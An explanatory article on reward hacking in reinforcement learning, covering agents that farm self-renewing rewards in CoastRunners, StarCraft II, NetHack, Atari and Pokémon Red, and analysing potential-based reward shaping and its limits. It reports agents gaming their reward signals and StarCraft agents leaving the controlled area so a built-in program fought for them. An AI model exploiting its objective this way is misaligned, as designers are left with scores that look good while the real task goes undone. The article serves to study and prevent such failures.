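Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and an attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100. An agent that always pursues the goal averages 0.19 points per step. Suppose the designer then mistakenly gives 1 point for each step on the stepping stone instead of subtracting 1. Pursuing the goal now averages 0.21 points per step, but staying on the stepping stone averages 1, so the agent does best by staying there. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

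This example is so sensitive because the agent can't reach the goal often but can return to the stepping stone repeatedly, or stay there. The bicycle and the football player fit this pattern well. The bicycle needs a long ride to reach its goal and the player needs a run up the field to score, but a little progress or a touch of the ball is always available. The Lego robot fits less well because its task had no rare and valuable goal. Its designers rewarded it at every step for staying on the path, but they didn't account for the direction of travel.

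### Losses that the robot doesn't see

Even a reward that penalizes lost progress can end up rewarding only gains if the robot's sensors miss the losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a real robot that learns to dribble a ball into a goal and calculates its reward from its own estimates of where the ball is. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the ball, moving the ball closer to the goal and facing the ball.

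The robot normally loses reward when it gets farther from the ball, which would also penalize a good kick. The researchers therefore switch off the reward for approaching the ball while the ball moves away from the robot and towards the goal. The robot can then kick the ball ahead without losing this reward and earn more by running after it. To repeat this indefinitely, it would have to keep bringing the ball back, which loses the reward for moving it towards the goal. Whether the loop could still yield a net gain depends on the sizes of the rewards and on a small penalty at every step.

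The researchers also reward progress only while the robot tracks the ball without interruption, because a bad estimate could otherwise look like sudden progress. But under this rule alone, the robot would lose nothing if the ball rolled backwards out of its sight, and it could then find the ball and earn reward for bringing it forward again. The researchers therefore add a penalty for losing sight of the ball, which grows with the time since the last sighting and reaches its maximum after half a second.

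The robot earns another 10 points when the ball crosses the goal line. Its estimates sometimes show the ball crossing when it didn't, so the researchers check separately whether the real ball went in.

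## Reward sources that renew themselves

The sorting robot and the bicycle had to undo their own progress before they could earn the same reward again. In many games the agent doesn't have to, because the game puts back whatever the agent earned points for removing. A penalty for undoing progress therefore can't stop the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly.

The condition from the sorting example still applies, but the environment now limits how short a pass can be. If an item takes 50 steps to reappear, even a perfect agent can collect it only once every 50 steps.

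### Three targets in a lagoon

The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

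The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

The timing explains how three targets can be worth more than a whole course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target reappears 9 seconds after a hit and that the boat needs 3 seconds to travel between targets in the lagoon. With one target, the boat would score once every 9 seconds and wait in between. With three, it would never wait, because the first would reappear by the time the boat returned to it. A fourth target would not raise the scoring rate, because the boat would still need 3 seconds to reach each one.

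Suppose that a race takes two minutes and passes 30 targets. In that time, the boat could score about 13 hits in a lagoon with one target, 27 with two and 40 with three. Removing one of the three targets would therefore make racing the better choice. But if the agent could play for five minutes, circling even two targets would score more than racing, because the boat could keep circling after the race would have ended.

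Dharna and colleagues make the same point about the real track. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different positions or the lagoon had not been there. The 20% margin suggests that they are right. If nearly all the agent's points came from the lagoon, and the targets' reappearance time limited how fast it scored, then targets that took 20% longer to return would have brought its score down to the human average. This estimate is rough because the post describes only one agent and doesn't report the reappearance time or episode length.

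OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, having people evaluate its episodes, or training it on many similar games so that it learns that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI added that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling.

Later work shows that feedback can also create loops. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on learned reward functions. These functions tended to reward agents before they reached the real reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching the suspect. Neither behaviour earned points in the games themselves.

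### Shields that grow back

A similar loop appeared in combat between small armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of battles built from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the agents share a reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning.

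Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that absorb damage before the units lose health. The shields grow back if the unit takes no damage for a while. In an account Samvelyan wrote for Dharna and colleagues, the reward counted lost shield points as damage. The trained agents repeatedly damaged the shields and let them recover instead of killing Protoss units when they had the chance.

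The reward values in later papers show how much such a cycle can earn. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) lists 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing all the enemies, on top of the points for damage. A zealot, a Protoss unit that fights at close range, has 100 health points and 50 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). If no shield grows back, a battle against five zealots is therefore worth 1,000 points, with 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. Each full regrowth of a shield adds 50 more, so four regrowths are worth as much as the bonus for winning.

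Suppose one zealot is left, with no shield and almost no health. Killing it earns about 210 points. Letting its shield grow back and removing it again earns 50 points, and the agents can still kill the zealot afterwards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, this delay increases the return only if it lasts 21 steps or fewer. Earlier in the battle the agents may not have to wait, because they can shoot at one zealot while another recovers.

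The benchmark counts a battle as lost if the agents are still fighting at the time limit. Agents that farm until the limit would therefore earn a high reward but have a low win rate, the benchmark's main measure. Samvelyan's account does not give figures for either.

The team patched the exploit, but Dharna and colleagues don't describe how. The fix may not have removed the reward for regrown shields. *SMAClite* (2023), a paper on a lighter version of the benchmark, still describes the original reward as the health and shield points removed from enemies. The program scales this reward so that a perfect battle should earn 20, and the paper warns that agents can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

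The program could remove the gain by subtracting points while a shield grows back, so that a full cycle adds up to zero before discounting. It could also do so by rewarding damage only when an enemy's combined health and shield fall below their lowest level so far. Both changes depend on the enemy's condition, whereas a penalty on the agents' actions would have to target "not shooting", which is sometimes good tactics.

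The benchmark also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which leaves nothing to farm. But Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units and fought quite competently, so the rewards rose and the team thought training was going well. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

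### Monsters, bonuses and extra lives

In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Killing monsters also raises the score, and new monsters keep appearing on levels the player has already explored. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly.

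The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins) and then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. In *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describe camping on the first level as an "intentional restriction of the agent" and write that many teams used strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress. The top three entries overall were hand-coded bots. The best neural entry, which seems to have been among those that stayed on the first level, used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else.

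So in at least some entries, people probably chose the camping and the learning algorithm did not discover it. The case is good evidence that the score rewarded camping, but weaker evidence that agents find such loops by themselves.

Camping protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but a character that doesn't explore easily runs out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the very large number of deaths from starvation. A resource that runs out can therefore limit how long an agent can farm one that renews itself. This limit is weak in NetHack, because a character can eat some of the monsters it kills.

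Camping was also far from the best way to earn points. The winning bot had a median score of 5,300, while human players who ascended averaged 6.98 million. A much stronger agent would have earned more by playing on, but in CoastRunners greater skill would have given the agent even more reason to circle. The NetHack score was a poor guide mainly for agents too weak to get far, although some expert humans deliberately ascend with a low score.

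The ranking rule even gave teams a reason to stop farming. Extra points in a game already well above the median did not improve a team's rank, so some entries ended such games early to save computing time. The second-placed hand-coded bot quit 44% of its games, and the best neural entry quit 46%.

Hambro and colleagues proposed ranking future entries by in-game achievements, but researchers still train on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) rewards its NetHack agents for each change in score and reports a separate measure of progress, based on games played by humans. Rewarding a specific goal is also risky because an agent can hallucinate that goal, as a later NetHack agent did.

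Atari games contain simpler loops. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) tested learning algorithms on 61 games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They call these loops suboptimal because the agent quickly found a small, steady reward and spent the rest of training on it instead of learning to score well.

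Two features of the training set-up may have made these loops harder to escape. The program limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large bonus for reaching a new level counted no more than a small one that the agent could collect repeatedly. Episodes could also last up to 100 hours, but ended early if the agent went five minutes without a reward. This rule stops frozen games but not farming, because a farming agent keeps receiving rewards.

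Agents can also farm rewards that are left at full size. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used such rewards to train agents with an evolutionary algorithm. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the dead enemy earned it an extra one, so it could repeat the process.

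This loop needs a new enemy and a new life on every pass. It also needs episodes to continue after a death, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Toromanoff and colleagues note that some other Atari studies end each training episode at the first lost life. Under that rule, the agent could have jumped only once per episode, even with the same game scoring.

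Another Q*bert agent completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the next round. The platforms blinked, and the agent gained close to a million points before the time limit. The trick was unreliable, since the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games.

In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It did not react when the invincibility ended.

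### Novelty that never runs out

Designers sometimes reward an agent for seeing something new, so that it explores even when the game offers few points. What counts as new depends on what the agent has already seen, so the reward should run out as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. But it won't run out if the surroundings keep producing new sights.

Peter Whidden described one such case to Dharna and colleagues. He was training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a major reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If no image was within a set distance of the current screen, the agent earned a reward and the program added that screen to the collection.

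At first this worked well, and the agent soon left its starting room. It then got stuck in a part of the starting town with animated water and flowers and other characters walking about. The movement kept producing screens that the program counted as new, and these were much easier to collect than screens from the next town.

Each screen could earn the reward only once, but there were too many possible screens for this limit to prevent farming. Suppose the water has 8 animation frames, the flowers have 4, and three characters can each stand in any of 20 places. That allows 8 × 4 × 20³ = 256,000 different screens, all of which an agent could see without moving.

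Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be from earlier ones to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. This probably worked because the animations change only a small part of the screen, while walking into a new area changes most of it. A threshold ignores the animations and still rewards discoveries if it is above the largest difference the animations can produce and below the smallest difference produced by something worth discovering.

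If *a* is larger than *b*, no threshold can do both. Pokémon Red probably contains an example. A small tree blocks an important path until the player uses a move called "cut". Removing the tree changes only a small patch of the screen, perhaps less than the water and flowers do, so a threshold high enough to exclude the flowers may also exclude the missing tree. In this game the agent would still earn a reward for the new area beyond the tree, but a small change might not always lead to a large one.

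Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that can't leave a screen of random pictures. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a list of objects instead of raw pixels, so that a flower counts as the same object when it moves. They warn that the agent might then find an endless supply of new combinations of objects. They also expect the source of the novelty to be harder to identify in more complex tasks than it was in Whidden's game.

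A later Pokémon Red agent, in *PokeRL* (2026), uses the player's position instead. It loses a little reward when it has visited the same tile more than three times in an episode, and loses more after five visits. Animated flowers can't affect that count, but the penalty also applies to useful return trips. The program also penalises repetitive button presses and gives a small bonus for breaking out of the pattern. The agent could farm that bonus if it could start a pattern and stop before the penalty outweighed the bonus.

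### Judging a reward together with its environment

Dharna and colleagues conclude from CoastRunners that designers have to analyse a reward function together with the whole environment. The StarCraft benchmark is a natural test of this, because its designers recommend the same default reward for all 14 battles. Six have Protoss enemies, whose shields grow back. In three others the enemies are all marines, which have no shields, so the reward can't produce the shield loop. One battle includes an enemy Medivac, which heals other units and might let agents farm damage in a different way.

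The other cases can be tested the same way, by leaving the reward alone and changing the environment. The last column of the table is inference, since nobody reports trying these changes.

| Game | What earns the reward | What renews it | Change that would end the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets | Targets reappear | Targets stay down |
| StarCraft II | Damaging shields | Shields grow back | Enemies without shields |
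| NetHack | Killing monsters on an early level | New monsters appear | No new monsters on explored levels |
| Bank Heist | Collecting a bonus | Changing level restores it | Collected bonuses stay collected |
| Q*bert | Luring an enemy off the edge | New enemies and extra lives | Episode ends at the first lost life |
| Pokémon Red | Seeing a new screen | Animations and walking characters | Still scenery |

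The lesson holds in all six games, but ending a loop doesn't make a reward good. Without new monsters, NetHack agents would have to explore to keep scoring, but the score would still measure progress towards ascending imperfectly. If the targets in CoastRunners didn't reappear, the agent would have to travel the course to find more, but it would still earn nothing for finishing the race.

The lesson is also slightly too strong, because a single reward at the end of the episode, as in Google's waste-sorting project or the sparse version of the StarCraft benchmark, rules out loops within the episode in any environment. The environment still matters for other kinds of reward hacking, such as the agents' leaving the battlefield.

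If an agent can earn a reward many times, the designer needs to know what makes the reward available again, how long that takes, and what else the agent can earn in the meantime. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared after a few seconds, and the agent could hit two others nearby while it waited.

### Dust, returned goods and refilled bins

All of these cases come from games, so applying them to physical robots is inference. Workplaces also have many things that renew themselves, such as dust that settles again, goods that customers return, and bins that workers refill. But a robot that repeats its work there is often doing its job, because an office that gets dusty again needs cleaning again. Repetition becomes a problem when the robot keeps returning to one source and neglects the rest of its work.

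If a cleaning robot earns reward for every gram of dust it collects, a neglected corner becomes more valuable as dust builds up, so the robot eventually has a reason to go there. If it instead earns 1 point for each patch of floor it turns from dirty to clean, it earns no more for cleaning a corner with a month of dust than one with a day's dust.

Suppose the robot cleans one patch a minute, and the entrance has ten patches that each get dirty again ten minutes after being cleaned. The robot can earn a point every minute without leaving the entrance. Travelling to another room takes time, and the patches there earn no more, so the best policy is never to clean the other rooms. The three targets kept the boat occupied in the same way.

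A shop robot that shelves returned goods can influence how soon its work comes undone. If it earns a point for each item it shelves, it would gain from placing items where they soon fall off. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and one step per second, reshelving an item that falls within a few seconds would be worth almost the full point, while reshelving one that comes back hours later would be worth practically nothing.

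A robot that earns a point for each part it takes from a bin might leave the hardest parts behind if a worker tops up the bin whenever it looks low. Easy parts keep arriving on top, so the robot never has to pick up the awkward ones wedged at the bottom, and its count of parts per hour would still look excellent. If the worker refilled the bin only once it was empty, the robot would have to pick up the awkward parts to earn more points, and the reward could stay the same.

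Like Whidden's agent, a robot that explores by looking for new images could get stuck, perhaps in front of a window, a computer monitor or a busy corridor. Raising the threshold would be less likely to help than in Pokémon Red, because a person walking past changes far more of the camera image than opening a drawer for the first time does.

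## Shaping with a potential function: the guarantee and its limits

Subtracting points for lost progress stops a bicycle from gaining points by going in circles, but it could also change the task in other ways, such as by penalizing a necessary detour so heavily that the agent avoids it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to choose the points so that this can't happen.

Their method starts with a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For the sorting robot it could be the number of objects in their correct bins, and for the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds a shaping reward:

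F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whichever potential the designer picks. It also says that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every possible environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is safe too, but it gives the agent no guidance.)

When γ = 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential. For example, the earlier line of positions, with 3 points for each step forward and −3 for each step back, has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

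### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the shaping rewards add these amounts to its return:

Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

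If the agent continues forever and γ is below 1, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term if the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term zero by giving every final state a potential of 0. Either way, the shaping total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

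An agent gains shaping reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and loses it again when it moves to a state with a lower potential or the episode ends. While it waits in a state with potential Φ, it loses (1 − γ)Φ per step. At γ = 0.99, for example, an agent waiting in a state with a potential of 4 loses 0.04 per step. If the potential is negative, the signs reverse, so the agent gains a little on each step it waits and receives the full magnitude of the potential when the episode ends.

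When rewards aren't discounted, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. In that case, it doesn't cover a robot that can loop forever.

### Why other added rewards can fail

The second claim is easiest to understand without discounting. If the added points sum to more than zero around a loop, an agent can earn more by looping than by finishing, as in the sorting robot example.

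Added rewards that total −2 around a loop can do harm, even though no agent would farm the loop. For example, a patrol robot might earn a task reward of 1 point for each lap of that loop. With the added reward, each lap loses 1 point overall, so the best policy is to stay still.

An added reward that is safe in every environment must therefore total zero around every loop, and any such reward comes from a potential. To find the potential, the designer can pick a starting state and let Φ(s) be the total added reward along any route from there to s. The choice of route doesn't matter, because if two routes had different totals, adding the same return route to each would make two loops that couldn't both total zero.

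With discounting, the designer can instead compare two routes from s to an end state e. Moving there directly adds F(s, e), while going through s′ adds F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e). If these amounts differ, the added reward can make the agent prefer a route that earns slightly less task reward. If they are equal for every pair of states s and s′, then F(s, s′) = F(s, e) − γF(s′, e), which is the theorem's formula with Φ(s) = −F(s, e).

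The theorem requires the potential form only if the guarantee must hold in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that it doesn't rule out all other shaping. For example, if the sorting robot's bins locked after each placement, the robot couldn't farm a point per placement. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. The potential form is useful when designers don't know which loops their environment contains.

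### The sorting robot with a potential

The sorting robot's designer can remove the point for each placement, keep the completion bonus B, and add shaping with a potential Φ equal to the number of objects sorted. Suppose four of five objects are in their bins, γ = 0.99, and the finished state has a potential of 0. In the returns below, the first step is not discounted, as in the telescoping sum.

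If the robot finishes now, it first picks up the last object. This leaves the count at 4 and gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04. Placing the object ends the episode and gives 0 − 4 = −4, or −3.96 after discounting, so the shaping rewards total −4.

If the robot loops, it spends two steps taking a sorted object out and two putting it back. The shaping rewards for these steps are −0.04, −1.03, −0.03 and +0.96. The discounted total for one loop is −0.158, and an endless series of loops adds up to −4. A designer who watched only the last step, where the reward is positive, might wrongly think that the robot was still earning points for re-sorting.

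| Plan | Shaping total | Return with a bonus of 10 | Shaping total if the finished state has potential 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | −4 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Loop ten times, then finish | −4 | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Loop forever | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Only the bonus now affects which plan is best, and any positive bonus makes it best to finish at once. When each placement earned a point, the bonus had to exceed 23.9 to do this.

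The last column shows what happens if the designer forgets the rule about final states and gives the finished state a potential of 5 because five objects are sorted. Here the mistake helps, because finishing gains 4.9 points over looping. But those points are now part of the task's reward, and the agent can also earn them by ending the episode in other ways.

In the earlier example, the robot needs 40 steps to place the object wedged in a corner, but it can end the episode in one step by knocking over a bin. If that bin is empty, four objects are still sorted, so this ending has a potential of 4 and a shaping total of −0.04, compared with −0.66 for finishing. With shaping, the robot does best by knocking over the bin if the bonus for finishing is below about 0.91, although under the task reward alone any positive bonus would make finishing better.

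Time limits raise the same problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the last state before a cut-off also needs a potential of 0. Otherwise the robot keeps its shaping reward when time runs out. With a 200-step limit, a robot that loops until the end would keep 4 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.54 points, so the bonus would have to exceed that. Without discounting, it would keep all 4 points.

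*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues for sometimes breaking the rule that all final states have a potential of 0. Under that rule, if only the goal earns a task reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. Keeping the final potential lets the agent distinguish near misses from other failures. This can speed up learning, but the designer gives up the guarantee.

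### A safe addition to a bad reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal behaviour under the designer's original task reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. *medR* (2026), a paper on rewards for medical treatment, notes that the guarantee is useful only if the original reward already defines ideal behaviour.

If the sorting robot's designer had kept the point per placement and added the shaping reward, the returns from looping and from finishing would have fallen by the same amount. With a bonus of 10, looping would still have beaten finishing by almost 14 points. A potential based on the boat's position along the CoastRunners course would not have drawn an optimal agent out of the lagoon, because looping there earned more points in the game's own score. Before shaping can help, a designer has to change the task reward so that looping no longer beats finishing.

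### A potential is a starting guess

Ng and colleagues tested their method in square grids where the agent started in one corner, had to reach the opposite one, and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted move towards the goal gained about 0.8 squares, so they estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They used the negative of this estimate as a potential and also tried half that potential.

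In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag, and the state recorded which flags the agent already had. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that well-chosen potentials greatly improved training efficiency in the grid tasks.

These potentials estimate the best return still available from each state. Ng and colleagues suggested this because exact values would make learning easy. Every optimal action would have an average shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew the exact values would already have solved the task.

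Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use such a table. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with the first learner's initial table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

After a step with task reward r, the learner with shaping compares its old estimate Q(s, a) with

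r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·)

where the last term is its best estimate for the next state. The other learner has Φ(s′) inside its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) inside its old estimate. When it subtracts one from the other, the same γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) appear. Given the same experiences, the two learners therefore make identical updates forever.

They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common methods do, because adding Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't change the comparison. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to an initial estimate of which states are good. Experience can correct that estimate, whereas a robot rewarded with a point per placement keeps receiving the point however much it learns.

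Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table of states could skip the shaping and just set the starting values. Because the two are equivalent, shaping can also make learning extremely slow, as starting values can. If the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high enough starting values and predictable moves, it grows only polynomially. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence between shaping and starting values doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

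### Safe shaping can still teach the wrong thing

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the theorem "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) argue that shaping can speed up learning by shortening the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good.

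Müller and Kudenko found that even a perfect potential can fail. In a 25-by-25 grid, they set each square's potential to the exact best return from that square. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

For example, suppose the sorting robot's completion bonus is 2 instead of 10. The last placement then earns 2 − 4 = −2, while each step of waiting earns only −0.04. Finishing is still the best policy, with a return of −2.02 against −4 for waiting forever. But a robot whose Q-values start at 0 receives a large loss the first time it finishes, and it will avoid finishing until its estimates for the other actions have fallen below its estimate for finishing.

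Müller and Kudenko remedy this by adding the same constant to every potential except those of final states, which stay at 0. For the sorting robot, subtracting 5 changes the potential from the number of objects sorted to minus the number left. The last placement now earns 2 + 1 = 3, and the shaping total for every plan is +1 instead of −4. The ranking of plans is unchanged, but finishing now looks good to the robot from the first attempt.

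In their grid experiments with a reward of 1 at the goal, only the constant that matched the starting values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Multiplying the potential by a larger number can't replace adding the constant, because it also increases the amount subtracted when the agent reaches the goal. If the potential just before the goal exceeds the reward for finishing, the agent receives a negative net reward for the last step.

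The shift caused its own problem when the agent lost 1 point per step. It required large negative potentials, so ending an episode anywhere earned a large shaping reward, even when the time limit ended it. Some agents then kept moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had happened to run out of time. By the theorem, such a loop is never optimal, but an agent with limited training can still get stuck in it.

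In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran a larger test with 160 training runs. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava, and it could see only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. They chose the main comparisons before the runs and changed only the reward.

One reward added points for each move closer to the goal and subtracted none for moving away, as in the first bicycle experiment. An agent that moved back and forth between two squares forever was calculated to collect about 2 points after discounting, which is on the same scale as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned its task, and almost all their test episodes contained loops. Another ten agents per task received the same distance information as a potential. All ten on the wall task learned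 to cross the wall, and seven of the ten on the lava task learned to cross the lava.

An agent could not farm that potential, but the potential still wasn't useful because it used the straight-line distance, which points an agent toward the lava instead of the gap. A second potential used the length of the shortest walkable path.

| Reward on the lava task, 7-by-7 view | Average success over training | Final success | Early episodes that ended in lava |
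|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |

The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could be due to chance. The deaths matter more for anyone with a physical robot. Because the potentials were negative, an agent that stepped into lava ended the episode and received the full size of its current potential as a reward. Halfway to the goal, that step earned +0.5, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. An optimal agent would avoid lava, since dying and succeeding have the same shaping total and only success earns the task reward. The theorem does not limit how many times an agent dies before it learns this.

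Loops also came back on the wall task with a 5-by-5 view, where three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and moved in loops until time ran out. All ten agents without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, agents collected 2.5 to 2.8 points before discounting in an episode that timed out, but only 2.1 in one that reached the goal, because the negative potential added a small reward for every step of waiting.

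Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that waiting lost points. Two of ten agents still never learned, so these small rewards can't fully explain the failures. The agent's limited view may have made the shaped returns too hard to predict, but the researchers did not test this.

### A humanoid that learned to run

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other simple systems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated MIT Humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They fixed the arms and trained the robot to use its ten leg joints to run at commanded speeds and turning rates.

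All agents received the same baseline reward for following the commands, with penalties for high torques, jerky movements and dangerous states. One group received only this reward. A second group also received direct shaping, which rewarded an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs at every step. A third group received the same three terms as potentials, so its agents gained reward only when the terms improved and lost reward when they got worse. The team trained each group ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone.

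Potential-based shaping only marginally improved speed and final reward, but it made training more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline alone. Both kinds of shaping corrected an odd gait with inward-turned legs that agents tended to learn from the baseline reward.

Direct shaping and potentials differed more clearly when the team varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct weights, the agents put the shaping terms ahead of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways. Performance changed much less with potentials. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping kept the robot lower, at an average height of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres with potentials.

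The full guarantee did not apply to these agents. The team found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learning algorithm kept γ = 0.99. This is equivalent to using the theorem's formula and adding a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), or 1% of the new state's potential, on every step. The running robot therefore received very weak direct shaping, which would help to explain why large weights did so little harm.

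The same change would cause a worse problem with the sorting robot. The robot would lose nothing by standing still with four objects sorted but would still lose 4 points by finishing, so it would finish only if the bonus for doing so were above 4 points.

### Why robot builders mostly used direct rewards

Jeon and colleagues write that most successful robot learning had relied on direct shaping without the guarantee. Robot rewards usually depend on the current state and action, and an engineer can write each term directly from a measurement, such as the robot's height. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) describes engineers defining each term and tuning its weight by hand, and mentions potentials as a recent alternative. The evidence for potentials came mostly from much simpler systems, and potentials could make training less stable if used exactly as the theorem requires.

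Another likely reason is that designers often want the extra terms to change the final behaviour. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on humanoid movement, rewards its robot for keeping its feet flat while standing and for moving its hands along set paths. A designer who adds these terms wants a particular gait, so they are part of the intended task. If they were written as potentials, they would not change which gait is optimal.

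Farming is also less of a worry in this kind of task. A running robot that earns reward at every step for staying upright is repeating what its designers want. The risk is greater in tasks that have an end, such as sorting or stacking.

### Potentials that change during training

A good potential is hard to write by hand, so researchers have tried to learn one while the agent trains. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. As Bahrpeyma explains, the program has to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches:

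F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The next step then starts from Φₖ₊₁, so the terms still cancel. Suppose the sorting robot's designer changes the potential from one point per sorted object to two. With four objects sorted, a waiting robot receives a one-time shaping reward of 0.99 × 8 − 4 = 3.92, which later shaping terms cancel. If a programming error made the code keep using the old potential for the state the robot leaves and the new one for the state it enters, the robot would earn 3.92 on every step for standing still.

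In algorithms that store past steps and reuse them later, it is easy to update only one of the two potential terms in a stored shaping reward, which breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both terms with the current potential restores the correct form, but the agent's learning target then changes whenever the potential does.

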